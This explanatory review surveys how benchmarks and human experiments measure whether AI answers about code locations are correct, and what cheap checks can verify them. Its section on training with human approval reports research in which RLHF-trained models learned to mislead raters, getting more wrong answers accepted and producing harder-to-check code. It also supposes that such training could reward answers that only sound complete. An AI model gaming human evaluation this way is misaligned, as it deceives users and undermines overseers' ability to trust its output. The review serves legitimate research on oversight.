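On Codebase QnA, OpenAI's models failed mostly by leaving out required information. In the largest group of items that Anthropic's models missed (46%), the model had explained the code without running it, so it had not checked deployment.

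An answer can also be accurate about the code and still send someone to the wrong place. In one *RepoProbe* question, a user asks whether a project could have a setting for where it saves its logs, because the program crashes on Windows while creating a link to the log file. GPT-5.2's answer identified the file to edit to add the setting, but that change would not have stopped the crash, because the cause was the link and not the folder. The project's maintainer recommended copying the file instead of linking to it.

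### How reliable the graders are

Language models grade the answers in all five benchmarks. Three groups of researchers compared their model graders with people.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues asked three software engineers to mark 800 answers as pass, partial or fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict as the majority of them on 84% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. The engineers were unanimous on most answers but not all, so no model could have agreed with all three every time. Claude agreed with the engineers less often on answers from the sub-agent search, which were longer and more complex.

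Agreement was higher when the grader judged one checklist item at a time. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with people on 200 such judgements, and Claude Opus 4.5, the grader they chose, had a kappa of 0.88. It gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of items. But small errors add up when an answer has to satisfy a whole list. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct items, a perfect answer to a ten-item question would fail 18% of the time.

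Peng and colleagues report average scores from three engineers but no measure of agreement on individual answers. The engineers ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the model grader, but they gave the best method 82 out of 100, while the model gave it 71. Nobody has compared the grading in *Code-QA-Bench* with that of human graders.

Checklists make grading more consistent. Yang and colleagues had the same model grade the same answers five times, once with overall marks like those in *SWE-QA* and once with checklists. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average score varied by 8.3 percentage points between runs with overall marks and by 3.2 with checklists. GPT-5.2's average was also lower with checklists, at 76% compared with 91% with overall marks. In one case, the grading model gave the same answer overall marks of 50% and 90% in two runs, because it judged differently whether one of the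 answer's statements contradicted the reference answer. With the checklist, it gave the answer 70% each time for leaving out a second solution. The checklist score was more consistent, but it doesn't seem to reflect whether the disputed statement was false.

### Whether graders notice invented names and omissions

A grader in *SWE-QA*, *Code-QA-Bench* or *RepoProbe* receives the question, the answer and some reference material, but not the code. It can easily detect when an answer omits something in the reference, but it has no direct way to check that a file named in the answer exists if the reference doesn't mention it.

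The penalties for invented names also vary. *SWE-QA* and *Code-QA-Bench* deduct marks for inaccurate statements, but in *Code-QA-Bench* an invented function name could also earn points for specificity. In *RepoProbe*, nine of the ten points are for facts from the reference answer, and the tenth is for clarity and the absence of severe fabrication. An answer with every required fact and one invented file could therefore score at least 90%. On Codebase QnA, an invented file would make an answer fail only if it conflicted with an item on the checklist. *SWE-QA-Pro* requires file paths and line numbers, which a script could check against the code. *Code-QA-Bench* already has such a check for the files listed with its reference answers, but its scoring rules don't apply it to the answers being tested.

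In every benchmark, an answer loses marks for an omission only if the reference includes the missing place, so it matters who wrote the reference. For *SWE-QA*, a model drafted the answers, and experts then changed an average of 42 words per answer, and the answers average 267 words. Claude Code drafted the answers for *SWE-QA-Pro*, and people compared them with answers they had worked out independently, which protects better against shared omissions. Nobody checked the *Code-QA-Bench* answers by hand. An automatic check found minor discrepancies in 62% of them, and they stayed in the benchmark. People wrote the *RepoProbe* answers and the checklists for Codebase QnA, though a developer who replies to a forum question is usually trying to solve one user's problem, not to list every relevant file.

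Agreement with human graders does not settle this, because the graders in Peng and colleagues' comparison had the same reference answers as the model, and those in Raghavendra and colleagues' had the same checklists. An incomplete reference, like an incomplete gold set, can lower the score of an answer that correctly names more places than the reference does. The grading instructions for *SWE-QA* suggest a lower relevance mark for information missing from the reference, unless it is clearly relevant and accurate, and a grader without the code can't confirm that it is.

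## Experiments on whether programmers recognise right and wrong answers about code

Benchmarks measure how often answers about code are wrong, but not whether the people who receive them notice. Researchers began studying a similar problem before language models could answer questions about code, using tools that list the lines most likely to contain a bug. Someone with such a list is in much the same position as the engineer with the password-reset claim, because both have to decide whether a machine has picked out the right places in code they didn't write.

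### Shown the faulty line, most people kept looking

The tools in these experiments run a program's tests and rank its lines, placing those that ran mostly in failing tests near the top. Researchers usually scored the tools by how high the faulty line ranked, which assumes that a programmer who reaches the line will recognise that it is faulty.

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested that assumption with graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. The students had 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs. One bug, in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, made square blocks rise when the player rotated them. The other, in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads XML files, made the library wrongly report that an opening tag and a closing tag didn't match. In the main experiment, 24 students used the list for one bug and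 ordinary debugging tools for the other.

The list saved little time on average. Students took 12 minutes 42 seconds with it and 14:14 without it on Tetris, and 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it on NanoXML. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list finished Tetris in 8:51 and those without it in 14:28, a significant difference. But Parnin and Orso singled out this group after noticing that some students had benefited more than others, so the result is weak evidence that lists help experts.

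The records of what students clicked are more relevant to location claims. Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have suspected the right line and wanted to rule out others, so this doesn't prove that all nine failed to recognise it. But ten minutes is a long time to spend ruling out other lines when the limit was 30 minutes.

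A faulty line often looks reasonable by itself. The Tetris bug was a wrong setting for how many orientations the square block has, and a reader can't tell that the number is wrong without knowing how the rotation code uses it. Similarly, a line in `check_reset_quota` that compares a count with three looks like a limit of three emails, but whether the limit applies per account or per network address depends on how another line computed the count.

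The students also skipped ahead in the list, turned back about ten times on average, and looked for entries that fitted their own theory of the bug. On Tetris they could pick out lines with words such as "rotation" or "square". NanoXML had fewer such clues, and several students gave up on the list after seeing too many entries they considered irrelevant. In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the faulty line from 7th to 35th place on Tetris, and from 83rd to 16th on NanoXML, made no clear difference. Four of the students with the altered Tetris list compensated by opening a different line in the same function.

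The list did seem to help in one way. Several students without it stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by changing the rotation code and left the wrong setting in place. No student with the list proposed that kind of fix.

*Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie et al., 2016) reports a much larger experiment, with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks. The tool's lists tended not to speed up debugging and may have slightly weakened people's ability to find faults. The researchers tracked attention during the tasks and found that participants usually just skimmed the lines the tool had pointed out.

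### Professionals with a failing test did much better

In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) objected that these experiments had used students and either two bugs or toy programs. They recruited 36 professionals with three or four years of experience and gave each four real bugs from large Java projects. One group had a list with the faulty line in the first five places, a second had a list with it in sixth to tenth place, and a third had no list.

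| List | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty line in places 1–5 | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Faulty line in places 6–10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

The times leave out failed attempts, which were most common without a list, so they probably understate the benefit.

How the professionals used the lists helps to explain the result. Nearly all of them set breakpoints on the first few lines listed, so that the program would pause there, then ran the failing test and looked at the values. One bug was a division that dropped the fraction from its result. All three people without a list failed to fix it, because the project is full of arithmetic and any of it could have been wrong. The three with the better list fixed it in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them said that the wrong type of number was obvious once the program had paused on the line.

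These people treated each entry as a guess and used the test to check it. Like the students, they didn't recognise the faulty line on sight. The engineer with the password-reset claim has no such test. If a test that included the gateway had already reproduced the missing emails, the engineer could raise the limit in `check_reset_quota`, see the test fail again and know that something else was blocking the emails.

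The second group was also close to an experiment with false locations, because the first five entries on its lists were all wrong. People worked through them and still fixed 94% of the bugs, but took about five extra minutes. The faulty line was five places lower on average than in the first group, so each additional wrong entry took roughly a minute to dismiss, which is about what the earlier examples assumed for a quick check.

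An AI assistant's mistakes may be harder to dismiss, however. Xia and colleagues filled the rest of their lists with randomly ordered lines that had run during the tests, whereas an assistant is more likely to suggest something plausible, such as `request_reset` in place of `check_reset_quota`. An assistant also usually presents one location as the answer, while the professionals knew they had a list of candidates. The professionals also had limited patience. Three quarters of them went through the first five entries in order, but only a third went on to the sixth in order. One said that after several wrong entries, "I don't use the tool anymore".

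A later replication produced a result between the two. In *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023), 26 developers of varying experience each worked on two bugs in real programs. Twelve (46%) found the bug when they had a list and five (19%) when they didn't. Those who succeeded with the list took 22% less time, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The list also led more developers to look at the faulty line, but some of them didn't recognise it as the cause of the bug.

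### Explanations helped more than locations in one experiment

In Alaboudi and LaToza's *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020), twenty developers debugged programs and wrote down their theories of what was wrong. They had only about two theories per bug, and those who had a correct one early were much more likely to succeed. Giving developers possible explanations made them six times more likely to succeed, while telling them where the fault was did not help them form more correct theories or fix more bugs.

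This is hard to reconcile with the results for professionals. With only 20 developers, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from locations, and its estimate of a sixfold difference is probably imprecise. But an explanation does give people a reason to think that a particular line is wrong, which they lacked in the earlier experiments.

AI assistants normally give both a location and an explanation. When both are right, the answer should be more useful than a bare list of locations, but a wrong explanation could do more harm than a wrong line number. In a preliminary study, Alaboudi and LaToza found that incorrect theories led developers to investigate irrelevant information and blocked their progress. An engineer who believes that `check_reset_quota` explains every missing email has little reason to look at the gateway.

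### Finding features in unfamiliar code

All of these experiments were about bugs, and fewer have looked at people searching for a feature. Wang, Peng, Xing and Zhao (2011), in *An Exploratory Study of Feature Location Process*, gave developers unfamiliar systems and six features to locate in two hours. The researchers divided the work into phases: searching for a starting point, extending the search from there, validating what turned up, and documenting it. Junior developers did better after the researchers taught them the methods others had used.

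An AI assistant takes over the first phase and presents its result as if the other phases were complete. A newcomer who accepts the answer skips the extending phase, when a developer is most likely to find a second limit. The newcomer also gets less practice at a skill that people can apparently learn.

De Souza and colleagues describe an experiment by Castro and colleagues in which 108 people looked for a feature in Rhino, a JavaScript engine used in several benchmarks. One group used Pangolin, a tool that applies the same kind of execution analysis to features, and the other used a tool that only shows which code ran. People with Pangolin located the feature more precisely. This is encouraging for tools that compare executions, but the experiment tested whether Pangolin's suggestions helped and did not include deliberately wrong ones.

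De Souza and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Wang and colleagues, with 58 participants, on a tool that matches the words of a bug report to files. Reports that named parts of the program led people to the faulty files faster but did not make them better at finding the bugs. Finding the right file is evidently only part of finding a bug, as the benchmark results for functions also suggested.

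### Better results with AI, but no better understanding

An engineer who knows a codebase well can sometimes spot a wrong answer from memory. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested whether people build up that knowledge when they use an AI to change unfamiliar code. They gave 15 graduate students a sports-analytics web application of 3,818 lines. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add a similar feature with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After each task, they answered eight questions about the code.

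Copilot clearly improved the students' code, which passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. The students also finished the first part of the task in about half the time, but their understanding did not improve. They scored 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference well within chance. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew something about the application, so practice should have raised the second score, though tiredness might have lowered it.

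Two of the questions tested whether students knew where things are in the code. One asked which files would need to change to add a new error message to a form. Students scored 67% on these questions without Copilot and 60% with it, and again the difference could be due to chance. Even after working on the application for an hour in total, students often couldn't say where a further change should go. People who can't answer that question are poorly placed to judge someone else's answer to it.

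Students who understood more also behaved differently while using Copilot. Qiao and colleagues split the group at the median score. The eight students at or above the median went straight from writing code to viewing code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Part of this difference arises because the higher scorers were more active and wrote more code, which gave them more occasions to look. After writing code, they went on to view code 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, about three times as much as the higher scorers.

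The experiment can't show whether checking improved the students' understanding. Students who were already better programmers may both check more and score higher, and people who already understand some code know what to check. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some students to check their code repeatedly.

Other experiments give a mixed picture. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, summarise three:

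- Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards.
- Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 participants.
- Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered and understood much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

The last result matters most for current practice, because agents do more of the work than chatbots or the older versions of Copilot.

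Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) reviewed 31 studies, from 2022 to 2024, of tools designed to explain code in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*. They concluded that the explanations were often inaccurate or unclear and that beginners struggled to ask for what they needed. In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) had 18 people explain short pieces of Java code with and without a tool that adapts its explanations to the reader's experience. The tool ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from April 2025. People were 26% faster with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their explanations were about as correct as without it. They still rated its usefulness at 4.3 out of 5, so a team shouldn't rely on newcomers' opinions to judge whether an assistant helps them understand a codebase.

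### People missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code

Oertel and colleagues' experiment most directly measures how well people notice when code doesn't do what its description says. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers first wrote one short Java method themselves and produced another with the help of Qwen3-32B, a model from April 2025. For a third method, they only read the description. The researchers then planted small faults in all three methods, such as changing a plus sign to a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code with the description beside it, and did not know how many there were.

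| Code | Faults found | Time spent | Wrongly marked places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 89% | 2 min 3 s | 2% of marks |
| Generated with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3% of marks |
| Not seen before | 67% | 4 min 8 s | 13% of marks |

The last row is the relevant one for someone opening a function an assistant has named. On unfamiliar code, people had a precision of 87% and a recall of 67%, in the terms used for location claims. They missed faults more often than they raised false alarms, even though they took twice as long as with their own code.

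These figures can go into the cost rule from earlier. A check that takes about four minutes and catches 67% of errors, each of which would waste an hour, is worth doing if more than about 10% of claims are wrong:

4.1 / (0.67 × 60) ≈ 10%

The 10% is only a rough guide. The mismatch in a wrong location claim is usually larger than a reversed condition. A function that counts emails for a monthly report is easy to tell apart from one that limits them, so a quick look may be enough. But the participants knew that the code contained faults, and an engineer who has just received a confident answer may read much less carefully. The methods were also short and fairly self-contained, whereas real functions call others, and the mismatch may be in one of those.

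Part of the advantage with familiar code came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the code they had generated. Such memory can't help with a codebase that someone else wrote.

Participants in the experiment took 14 and a half minutes on average to program with the model and almost 25 minutes without it. Screen recordings show that they did about the same amount of checking either way. For example, 27 people ran the supplied tests on the generated code, and 25 ran them on code they had written themselves. Ten participants admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described any remaining trouble as "a problem for my future self".

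### More detailed explanations brought more trust, but not more agreement

An assistant can make checking easier by linking each part of its explanation to the code. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how this affects people who review proposed changes. Thirty-four people who could program in Python, about half of them working developers, each judged nine real pull requests. Each pull request changed a simple algorithm and had fewer than 55 lines. GPT-4o (May 2024) recommended accepting or rejecting each one. For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw the reasons for it, and for the other three, they saw the reasons plus detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

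| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.4 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.8 | 89% |
| With reasons and detailed explanations | 4.0 | 77% |

People trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they also overruled it then about twice as often as when it gave only reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave people more to question. In their written comments, participants expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning only when they had seen the fullest explanations.

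The experiment can't show that detailed explanations make people better at catching errors, because every AI recommendation matched the project's decision. There were no wrong recommendations to catch, so every disagreement counts as a false alarm. One participant noticed that the AI's reasons seemed to contradict its conclusion and overruled the recommendation. The experiment counts that decision as a mistake, even though it came from the kind of careful reading one would hope for.

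The difference between 89% and 77% may also be due to chance, since it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A programming error showed some pull requests more often with one type of explanation than with another, so some of the difference could come from the pull requests themselves. The evidence is clearer that giving reasons raised agreement compared with a bare recommendation, and that the fullest explanations raised trust compared with no explanation. Reasons might raise agreement with wrong recommendations just as much, which Gao and colleagues propose to test by deliberately including flawed recommendations.

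The results suggest caution about using trust ratings to evaluate an assistant, because the version people said they trusted most was not the one whose advice they followed most often.

### People told to expect mistakes still missed what was absent

Some people who receive answers about code can't read code. A manager might ask an assistant whether the company's website limits reset emails and have only the written answer to judge by. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people in a similar position. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience judged eight analyses of sales data. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from July 2024, had written and run the code, but the participants saw only a description of each analysis's methods and results.

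To encourage scepticism, the researchers put a highlighted note on every task warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice, had participants restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and gave the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Even so, participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

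Participants were better at noticing explicit mistakes than omissions. When the AI investigated sudden peaks in sales, most of them didn't point out that it had ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. Nobody named the factors that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. If people miss omissions of things they know well, they are unlikely to notice when an AI's answer about a codebase leaves out a gateway they have never heard of.

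One omission was easier to spot because the question itself showed what a complete answer should contain. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then repeated the survey with 18 new participants and broke the descriptions into numbered steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the pricing task noticed the problem. When the steps also came with alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because there was more to read.

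This suggests that naming the places to check in the question can make some omissions in location claims visible. If the engineer asks where the limit is "in the website's code, in the gateway and in the email service", an answer that covers only the website's code is obviously incomplete. But the engineer has to know that the gateway and the email service exist, and a newcomer may not.

The experiment is limited as evidence about code because the participants judged data analyses. Many of the flaws were also matters of judgement, and people may have noticed some problems without writing them down. Strong warnings, a reward and a specific request to find mistakes weren't enough to make this kind of checking reliable, but every participant received the warnings, so the results don't show whether the warnings helped.

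### Training on human approval

The people in these experiments judged answers from a finished model, but developers also use human judgements during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

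In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answered questions about long passages of text and solved programming problems, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained model's code was harder to read, and it produced more incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

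Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The raters checked only some things, and training improved those. The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current coding agents. None of the AI-assistance experiments described above compared a model before and after this kind of training, so they can't show whether the effect has shrunk or grown.

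The same mechanism could plausibly affect location claims. If raters check an answer by opening the function it names, training would discourage invented functions, because raters catch those at once. It would do little to discourage omissions, and it might even reward the phrase "and nowhere else", since raters may prefer an answer that sounds complete. The errors that remained would mostly be ones that users can't see either.

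### No experiment has planted false location claims

No published experiment appears to have given people false statements about where functionality lives and measured how many they noticed. The existing designs each cover part of the question:

| Experiment | What participants had to notice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | That the first lines on a list were not faulty | Plausible wrong answers, and cases with no failing test |
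| Oertel and colleagues | That code did not match its description | People who don't expect an error |
| Gao and colleagues | Nothing, since all the advice was correct | Whether people catch wrong advice |
| Virk and Liu | Mistakes and gaps in a written analysis | Programmers who can open the code |

Together, these experiments support a fairly confident guess that programmers who open the code and have some way of testing it will catch most false locations within minutes, and that those who only skim will catch fewer. The experiments don't show how many fewer. The evidence on omissions is much thinner and comes from people who weren't programmers, but it suggests that people notice few of them.

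Researchers could easily test this by giving engineers an unfamiliar codebase and an assistant's answer to a question about it. Some answers would be correct, some would name a plausible but wrong function, and some would omit a second place, such as the entry in `gateway.yaml`. The correct answers are essential because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Participants should also have an ordinary task, such as raising the limit, and no hint that the answer might be wrong. In both experiments where people looked for real errors in text or code, the researchers had told them there were errors to find.

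The experiment could be small if people hardly ever notice omissions. If 30 engineers each received one incomplete answer and none noticed, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate would be about 10%, by the same rule of three that applies to clean checks. Measuring a rate near 50% would take more people. With 30 engineers and 15 detections, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

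## Tests of cheap ways to check a location claim

Engineers who can't tell that an answer is wrong by reading it can still test it. They can look up the cited lines, follow references through the code, record what runs, disable the cited code, or ask a model again. These checks can take anywhere from milliseconds to an afternoon, and a false claim can pass any of them.

### Looking up the cited file and lines

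A script can open the version of the code that the agent read and confirm that each cited file exists, is long enough to include the cited lines, and contains the named function. The password-reset claim passes because `accounts/reset.py` contains `check_reset_quota` at lines 88 to 104, but this confirms only that the cited code exists.

A script can also compare a model's citations with the text in its prompt. Arafat (2025) built a system that searches a codebase for passages related to a question, puts them in the prompt, and tells the model to cite a file and a range of lines. The system then checks whether each cited range overlaps one of the passages, which takes about 15 milliseconds. The test used 180 questions about 30 Python repositories and six small models, including CodeLlama 13B and Mistral 7B.

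The check flagged 8% of the answers, with rates ranging from 2% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B to 19% for Mistral 7B. The six models' rates average 10%, so the 8% is approximate. Arafat inspected 32 flagged answers and found that 31 cited files that didn't exist or code that the model hadn't seen. The other citation narrowly missed a passage because of where the system had split the file. All six models are old and weak by current standards, so the rates probably overstate how often a current agent invents a citation.

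The paper reports "92% citation accuracy with zero hallucinations", but its check only tests whether citations overlap the retrieved text. An answer counts as accurate if at least one citation does. In about a third of the answers counted as accurate, the model had given no valid citation, so the system added one pointing to the passage its search had ranked highest. That citation always passes, even if the passage has nothing to do with the answer. "Zero hallucinations" therefore means that the accepted citations point to text that was in the prompt. A model can still cite a real function and describe it wrongly, and Arafat acknowledges that the check can't detect this.

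The check can't detect omissions either. The paper says verification would prevent errors such as explaining how a web library routes requests but leaving out the file that defines the relevant error, but a program that checks citations can't check one that is missing. Of the 180 questions, 112 needed evidence from several files. The system gathered complete citations for 58% of these by comparing text, and for 82% when it also followed import statements. In the remaining 18%, every citation could be valid and the answer still incomplete. The system indexed only Python files, so it could never have retrieved `gateway.yaml`.

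Checking a citation against the codebase catches different errors than checking it against the agent's log. The log can show that a model correctly cited a file in a popular library from memory, without opening it, and the codebase can show that lines have moved since the agent read them. Most coding agents record which files they read, so a script could run both checks. If the function isn't at the cited lines, the script should look for it elsewhere in the file before rejecting the claim.

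These checks are quick enough to run on almost every answer. The main danger is that people read too much into a pass. One of five developers who tried Arafat's system said, "I trusted the explanation because I could immediately check the cited code". Being able to check the code is a weaker reason to trust the explanation than having checked it.

### Searching for names and following references

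Static analysis examines code without running it. Many code editors use it to list every place that calls a given function. In the password-reset example, an engineer could use such a list like this:

1. Read `check_reset_quota` to confirm that it limits emails.
2. List its callers, which leads to `request_reset`.
3. Find what calls `request_reset`, which leads to a table that connects it to the web address `/account/recover`.
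4. Search every file, including configuration files and files that the version-control system ignores, for `/account/recover`.

The last search finds the second limit in `deploy/gateway.yaml`. The address works better than words from the question because the website and the gateway both need it to handle the same request. Names of database tables, settings and messages are useful search terms for the same reason.

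This search can also fail if the gateway limits everything under `/account/`, because its configuration might not contain the full address. The engineer could search for `/account` instead, but would have more irrelevant matches to read.

Some connections exist only while a program is running. For example, a program might join the words "check_", "reset" and "_quota" and then call whichever function has that name. An editor would list no callers for `check_reset_quota`, and a text search would find the full name only where the function is defined, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the function is unused. The opposite mistake can happen when a setting switches a limit off. The references to the limit stay in the code, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the limit still applies.

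In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how well static analysis detects uses of nonexistent library features, a problem related to false location claims. Six language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B, wrote Python programs that needed existing libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the programs used a library feature that doesn't exist. Static tools detected between 14% and 85% of these features, depending on the model and the benchmark.

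The researchers also examined 200 invented features from each of three benchmarks by hand. The table shows their combined results for two standard tools, mypy and Pyright.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

In many cases, the flagged program did contain an invented feature, but the warning was about something else, so an engineer who followed it would start in the wrong place. The tools also raised false alarms. On BigCodeBench, only 32% of the Claude 3 programs that Pyright flagged contained any error, and Pyright flagged only 20% of the programs that contained one.

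Many of the misses happened because values change type as a program runs. For example, averaging one column of a data table produces a different type of object than averaging two columns. A tool that doesn't track these changes can't tell which functions the result supports. No static tool could have handled some of the other cases, because the task description was ambiguous or the benchmark's own tests were faulty.

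These percentages can't serve as error rates for location claims, because checking whether `accounts/reset.py` defines a certain function is much easier than checking whether a library call is valid. But listing every caller of a function has the same weakness in Python, because identifying which function a call will reach often requires the type of the object a variable holds. Such lists should be more complete in languages with declared types, such as Java and Go, though Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested only Python.

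### Comparing what runs with and without the behaviour

An execution trace records what the program actually did, so it includes calls that a static tool can't predict. Comparing runs with and without a feature is called software reconnaissance, a name Wilde and Scully gave it in 1995.

Suppose the engineer records three runs of the website on a laptop. In the first, a customer requests a reset and gets an email. In the second, a customer changes their email address and gets a confirmation. In the third, a customer asks for a fourth reset within an hour and the website rejects the request.

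| Function | A: reset email sent | B: address changed | C: fourth reset refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| `handle_request` | ran | ran | ran |
| `find_account` | ran | ran | ran |
| `request_reset` | ran | | ran |
| `check_reset_quota` | ran | | ran |
| `update_address` | | ran | |
| `send_email` | ran | ran | |

Removing B from A leaves two functions:

A \ B = {`request_reset`, `check_reset_quota`}

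This locates the code specific to password resets. It drops `send_email`, which a reset also needs, because changing an address sends an email too.

To find the code that enforces the limit, the engineer should compare the trace of a refused request (C) with the trace of an accepted one (A). If the traces record only functions, C \ A is empty, because `check_reset_quota` runs whether or not it refuses the request. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that no code is specific to the limit. The engineer needs traces that record individual lines, so that the line that refuses the request appears in C but not in A.

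A trace is good evidence about implementation, and a trace from the live system is also evidence about deployment. But traces are weak evidence of completeness. For example, none of the three runs went through the gateway, so they could not reveal the gateway's limit.

Reproducing the customers' complaint would work better. In a test copy that includes the gateway, the engineer could send 21 requests from one network address, each for a different account so that no account reaches its limit of three emails. The first 20 requests would leave traces in the website, but the 21st would fail without leaving any, not even a record of `handle_request`. Something must have stopped it before it reached the website, so the claim that the limit is enforced nowhere else is false. The missing trace doesn't identify the gateway, but the engineer would know to look at whatever handles requests before the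 website does.

In the experiment with Pangolin, comparing executions helped people look for a feature, but they had no claim to check. Recording executions can also slow a program considerably, according to Dit and colleagues. A company might therefore record only a small share of the requests on its live system.

### Switching the code off

A function can run during a behaviour without causing it. To test whether `check_reset_quota` enforces the limit of three resets, the engineer can change it in a test copy so that it always allows the request, then ask for four resets for one account. If the fourth email arrives, the function was enforcing the limit.

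Debugging researchers use a similar idea. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes mutation-based fault localisation, in which a tool alters statements in a program and observes how the test results change. A statement is suspected of containing the bug if altering it changes the results in a way that suggests a fault. This method is used to find bugs, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often switching code off correctly confirms or refutes a location claim.

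If changing the code stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that code, but the code may not implement it. Disconnecting the database would also stop reset emails, along with nearly everything else the website does. So the engineer should check that unrelated behaviour still works after the change.

If the behaviour continues, the claim may still be right, because another piece of code may be doing the same job. Suppose the function and the gateway both allowed three emails per account:

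| Limit in the function | Limit in the gateway | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refused |
| Off | On | Refused |
| On | Off | Refused |
| Off | Off | Allowed |

The function and the gateway both enforce the limit, so switching off only one would change nothing. An engineer who switched off only the function might conclude that the assistant had named the wrong code, and one who switched off only the gateway's limit might wrongly rule out the gateway. The same test could mislead people working on a program such as ZeroClaw, which has three independent implementations of rate limiting, wherever two of them apply to the same request.

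It is better to switch off every suspected place together and then restore them one at a time. With three places, this takes four runs, while testing every combination with at least one switched off takes seven. If the refusals continue with all three off, there is at least one more place to find.

In the actual password-reset example, the limits have different thresholds, so the second is easier to expose. With `check_reset_quota` switched off, the fourth email arrives, and an engineer who stopped there would consider the claim confirmed. But if they kept sending requests from the same address, the 21st would be refused. The known limit is off, so the refusal must come from somewhere else. The engineer can therefore discover that the claim missed a limit without knowing where that limit might be.

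The test has to include the gateway, however, and cover enough requests and customer locations. Otherwise it would miss a limit of 500 requests a day, or one that applies only to customers in another country. It should also run on a test copy of the website, since switching off a protection on the live one would expose real customers.

### Asking again, or asking another model

An engineer can ask the AI again in a few seconds, but the reply is another location claim that needs the same checks as the first. People who ask again usually hope that agreement between the answers will make those checks unnecessary.

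AutoFL, an early bug-finding system by Kang, An and Yoo, ran an OpenAI model repeatedly and ranked locations higher when more runs named them. In each run, the model explored the codebase by calling search functions. According to *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program* (2025), AutoFL located 149 of 353 bugs (42%) in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. That result came from models that are now several generations old.

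*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how strongly agreement among a model's answers indicates that they are correct, though on science and mathematics questions. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The models answered each question 50 times per run, and agreement was the share of those answers that matched the most common one.

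Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement among its answers but benefited least from it. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. These models date from April 2025, but a smaller check found the same overconfidence in newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7.

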